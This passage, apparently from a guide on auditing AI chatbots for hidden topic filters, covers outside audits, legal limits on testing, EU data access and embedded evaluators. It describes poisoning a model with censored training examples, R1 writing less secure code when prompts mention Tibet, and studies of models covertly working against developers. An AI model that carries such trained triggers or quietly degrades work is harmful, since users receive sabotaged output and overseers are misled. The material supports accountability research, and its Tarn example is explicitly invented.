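InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code, less likely to research it first, and shallower in its reasoning. These symptoms closely match what Anthropic later reported. But either lower reasoning effort or a bug that discarded earlier reasoning could produce them, so outsiders couldn't tell from the symptoms alone which change was responsible.

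Even Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug. It found the third problem, an instruction to keep answers short, by deleting lines from the system prompt one at a time and rerunning its tests. One test showed a 3% drop. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, an outsider comparing two separate groups of tasks would have needed about 2,900 tasks per group to detect the drop reliably.

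The users' theories were partly right. Two of the changes did harm that Anthropic hadn't expected. In the third, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort to make Claude respond faster, even though its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results. It announced that change inside the product. Still, users who said the company had knowingly made Claude Code less capable were closer to the truth than its statement, "We never intentionally degrade our models", suggests. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that intentionally made the model less capable on one subject.

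### What the tests can't say about intent

Outside tests can establish that a chatbot's answers depend on the subject, and sometimes which layer is responsible. They seldom show what anyone at the company intended. A person, or a tool that a person set up, must have created any list of names in a filter, but the David Mayer case shows that this explains little about why any particular name is on it.

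Intent is even harder to infer when the effect comes from training. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and became more likely to censor other Chinese topics. A developer could add such examples on purpose or include them unknowingly in data copied from another model, and the finished model would behave the same way in either case.

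Training can also have unintended effects. CrowdStrike tested R1 on 50 programming tasks, adding irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of R1's programs had serious security flaws. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. This was one of 121 combinations CrowdStrike tried, so the gap might well shrink in a new test, but several other politically sensitive details also made the code significantly worse.

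This would look like sabotage to a Tibetan engineer. CrowdStrike says it can't determine the reason, but it doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. This is only a hypothesis, but it shows how deliberate censorship of one subject could accidentally harm work on another.

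The company's intent doesn't change the effect on the user. A teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer gets the same error whether OpenAI blocked the name by mistake or on purpose. Insecure code from DeepSeek is equally easy to attack whatever the company intended. Testers therefore have good reason to publish a confirmed effect without waiting to learn the motive, and to expect the company to fix or disclose it.

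But intent does affect what happens next. A company that filtered a subject by mistake will usually correct the error once someone points it out, and the correction should last, whereas a company that wants to suppress the subject can remove the filter that outsiders found and put another in a layer they can't inspect. People also need to know whether the filtering was deliberate when they decide whether to trust the product with other subjects. Political censorship is a serious accusation, and it would be unfair to engineers who had only mistyped a rule.

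If verifiers never discussed intent, companies could call every discovery a glitch. Repeated tests can make that excuse somewhat less plausible. Suppose a chatbot has eight separate faults that affect questions about politicians, and all eight protect the same party. If each fault were equally likely to favour either of two parties, the chance of all eight favouring the same one would be 0.8% (2 × 0.5⁸). This calculation works only if the tester has looked equally hard for faults favouring each party.

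Even a lopsided record like that would be circumstantial, because the faults might share a cause, such as a tool trained on one biased list. Stronger evidence of intent usually comes from inside the company, for example in a written instruction, an internal message or an employee's account. Unusually, Grok showed its users the instruction.

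## Access, legal limits and publication

Many methods that can confirm a hidden filter break the company's own rules. A sock-puppet audit needs fake accounts, a large test of a website needs a script, and studying an app's code is reverse engineering. In their 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI and Anthropic banned reverse engineering and automated collection of answers outside the API, and required accurate registration details.

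The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end an audit halfway through. Someone who types matched prompts by hand into their own account runs much less risk. Terms of service change, so testers should save a copy of the version in force on the day they test.

### When breaking the terms becomes a legal problem

US researchers used to fear prosecution as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. If a website's terms decide what is authorised, creating a fake profile that breaks those terms could be a crime. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the five audit designs, challenged the law in 2016 with other researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that their plan to break the sites' terms would not violate the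 Act, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling.

A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, which involved a police officer who was paid to search a licence-plate database. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his motive. It treated access as either allowed or not, but left open whether a contract can forbid access or only a technical barrier can. Logging in to an account the tester created is therefore probably safe, while evading a block after the company has banned the tester is riskier.

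In 2022, the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. The same policy protects good-faith security research, but that protection may not cover tests for a topic filter, which isn't obviously a security flaw.

None of this stops a company from suing for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court held that the data company hiQ had probably not violated the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of the platform, over research that involved scraping. A judge dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a group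 that wins has to pay lawyers and spend months on its defence.

Reading an app's encrypted files raises a separate issue because US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to create an exemption for research into bias and similar problems in generative AI. The Librarian reasoned, perhaps correctly, that researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, not the copyright rule, but the decision left both obstacles in place.

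### Proposals for a safe harbour

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to protect people who test their products in good faith and follow their rules for reporting problems. Companies would promise not to sue these people (a legal safe harbour) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Someone could claim to be a researcher while trying to extract dangerous material, so they suggest having universities or other trusted bodies vet applicants.

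Companies have adopted some protections for outside testers, mostly for those looking for security bugs. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, which is what most filtering complaints are about. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a safe-harbour statement for AI research, but it protects testers only from companies that adopt it. Testers should assume a company can close their accounts for testing its model's answers unless it has promised in writing to protect such tests.

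### Data access under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to data from the largest online services in the European Union. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so in early December researchers can prepare requests but can't yet rely on the new duties.

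Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), they apply for data that isn't public through a national regulator, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must help to detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights, or assess what the company does about them. A complaint that ChatGPT refuses questions about a candidate in a German election would fit easily, but one about an American senator probably wouldn't.

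OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it might well object to disclosing a filter's rules on those grounds. Researchers may do better to ask for daily counts, such as the total number of messages about each party and how many of them an output filter blocked. They could calculate a refusal rate from those counts, which they can't do from user complaints.

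Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 40(12) gives researchers without vetted status, including those at nonprofits, a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That may not be much, because most answers appear only to the person who asked. Still, the right can override a ban on scraping. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms stopped eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

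It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but in many conversations ChatGPT never searches the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this isn't settled. If OpenAI successfully argued that the chat function doesn't count, a filter on ordinary chat could fall outside Article 40.

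Article 40 also covers some other AI products because they are part of a designated search engine. Stanusch and colleagues give Copilot in Bing as an example, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40 does not give researchers access to data from chatbots without such a designation.

Data that companies supply can also be flawed. Jeon and colleagues cite an analysis of TikTok's research API in which most of the videos it returned dated from the first day of a month. Researchers who get data from OpenAI should therefore also send their own prompts and check whether the two sets of results agree.

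### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A few outsiders now work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a group from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Its six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

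Developers' rights over what METR publishes have varied in its recent work. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text of a June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR also concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds, so these terms evidently allowed unwelcome findings.

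OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes work by four assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether models covertly work against their developers, METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

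*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo independently establishes it. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has editorial control and takes no payment, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

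Critics say this is much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

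Neither scheme appears to cover consumer complaints about filtering, and users who suspect an app is blocking a subject can't ask these teams to investigate. OpenAI wrote that its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", and METR's work at Anthropic concerns large-scale risks from the models.

An assessor who happened to find a topic filter might also struggle to publish the details, since the rule would be non-public information. A small addition to these agreements could help by letting outsiders who had confirmed a filter submit one narrow question, such as whether the live product contains a rule about a particular name, and letting the assessor publish a yes or no. The company wouldn't have to reveal the rest of its list.

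### A verdict in four grades

Until something like that exists, most verifiers will have to publish with incomplete evidence. A single label of "true" or "false" hides how far they got, so it is better to use four grades that match the questions they set out to answer:

| Grade | Evidence needed | What the verifier can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Event confirmed | A recording or full transcript, checked for editing and missing messages | This account got this response at this time |
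| Recurs | Repeated runs in new chats on the same setup | The chatbot did it in a stated share of attempts |
| Depends on the trigger | Matched controls and a plan written in advance | The chatbot does it more often for this subject than for a similar one |
| Cause known | Evidence of where the filter is and why it is there | The company, or a fault, produced the effect in a stated way |

Each grade requires the ones above it. The word "censorship" should usually wait for the last, because outside tests seldom show intent.

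Every claim also needs a date and a build number, because a statement such as "ChatGPT refuses this question" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Companies don't always publish a version. Hartmann and colleagues give a model date for only two of the five commercial moderation services in their overview. When no version is published, the exact time of each run is the best substitute.

### The evidence package

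The package should let another tester repeat the work without asking the original tester for help. It should contain the dated plan, every prompt in the order sent, every response (including errors), the setup recorded for each run, the scoring instructions and labels, the analysis code, and a list of any runs the tester excluded, with reasons. If an LLM scored the answers, the package should also include the LLM's exact version.

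If the tester publishes every prompt, the company could change how the product responds to those prompts and leave the filter in place. To guard against this, the tester can withhold a random third of the matched pairs and publish a hash of the file that contains them, to prove later that nobody changed it. If the company announces a fix, the tester can run the withheld pairs to check whether it works on questions the company hasn't seen.

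The package should also disclose the tester's funding and relationship with the company. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An unpaid volunteer can do much the same in a paragraph that states who funded the test, what access the company gave and whether the company saw the findings before publication.

### The company's reply and the donors' privacy

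The tester should send the company the findings before publishing them, with enough detail for the company to find the affected requests in its records. The tester can also ask specific questions, which are harder to avoid than a general request for comment, such as whether any rule mentions the name, when that rule took effect and how many accounts it affects.

The tester should run the full test again just before sending the letter and once more after the reply. If the refusals stop a day after the company hears about them, readers should know. Five working days is usually enough for a reply. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them. That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but users of a product with a hidden filter usually benefit from learning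 about it sooner. The company can correct errors but shouldn't get to approve the text.

Donated chats need more care than the tester's own. Details such as a rare illness and a small town could identify the donor even after the name is removed, and a conversation's exact time or ID could let the company identify the donor and close the account. It is safest to use the donor's chat as a lead, reproduce the effect with a clean prompt on a test account, and publish that run instead. If only the original chat shows the problem, the donor should approve the exact excerpt before publication, and the tester should get separate permission before sending it to the company.

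### Grading an invented report

Suppose a user in Dublin posts that a chatbot called Tarn is "burying the strike at Harvell to protect an advertiser". Tarn, the supermarket chain Harvell and the numbers below are invented.

The user supplies a screen recording from 3 November 2026, made on build 8.4.1 of the Android app, which confirms that Tarn gave a stock refusal to a question about the Harvell strike. The user then asks the question in 20 new chats, alternating with the same question about a strike at a rival chain, Melby. Tarn refuses the Harvell question 17 times and the Melby question once.

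Next, the tester sends 40 matched pairs of strike questions from the user's account, running each prompt five times and taking the majority result. Tarn refuses only the Harvell question in 15 pairs and only the Melby question in 2 (p = 0.002, McNemar's exact test). On their own, these results seem to support the complaint. The plan also included 20 pairs about opening hours and refunds, and Tarn refuses only the Harvell question in 11 of those and only the Melby question in none (p = 0.001). The refusals therefore depend on Harvell's name, and they occur even when the question doesn't mention the strike.

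Tarn's API answers all of the same questions, which suggests that the filter is in the app and not in the model's training. The tester writes to the company on 16 November. Four days later, the company replies that scammers had been offering fake Harvell vouchers and that an employee had put the name on the wrong blocklist. The next day, Tarn answers all 20 repeats and the pairs the tester had withheld.

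The quick fix makes it very likely that the company controlled the filter, but it doesn't confirm the story about vouchers. The verdict therefore stops at "depends on the trigger", and the published version might read:

"Tarn's Android app (build 8.4.1), used on one free account in Dublin from 3 to 16 November 2026, refused most questions about strikes at Harvell and many about Harvell's opening hours and refunds. It answered most matched questions about Melby. The app's maker says it blocked the name "Harvell" by mistake. Tests on 21 November found no remaining block, but could not confirm that explanation or show how many other accounts were affected."
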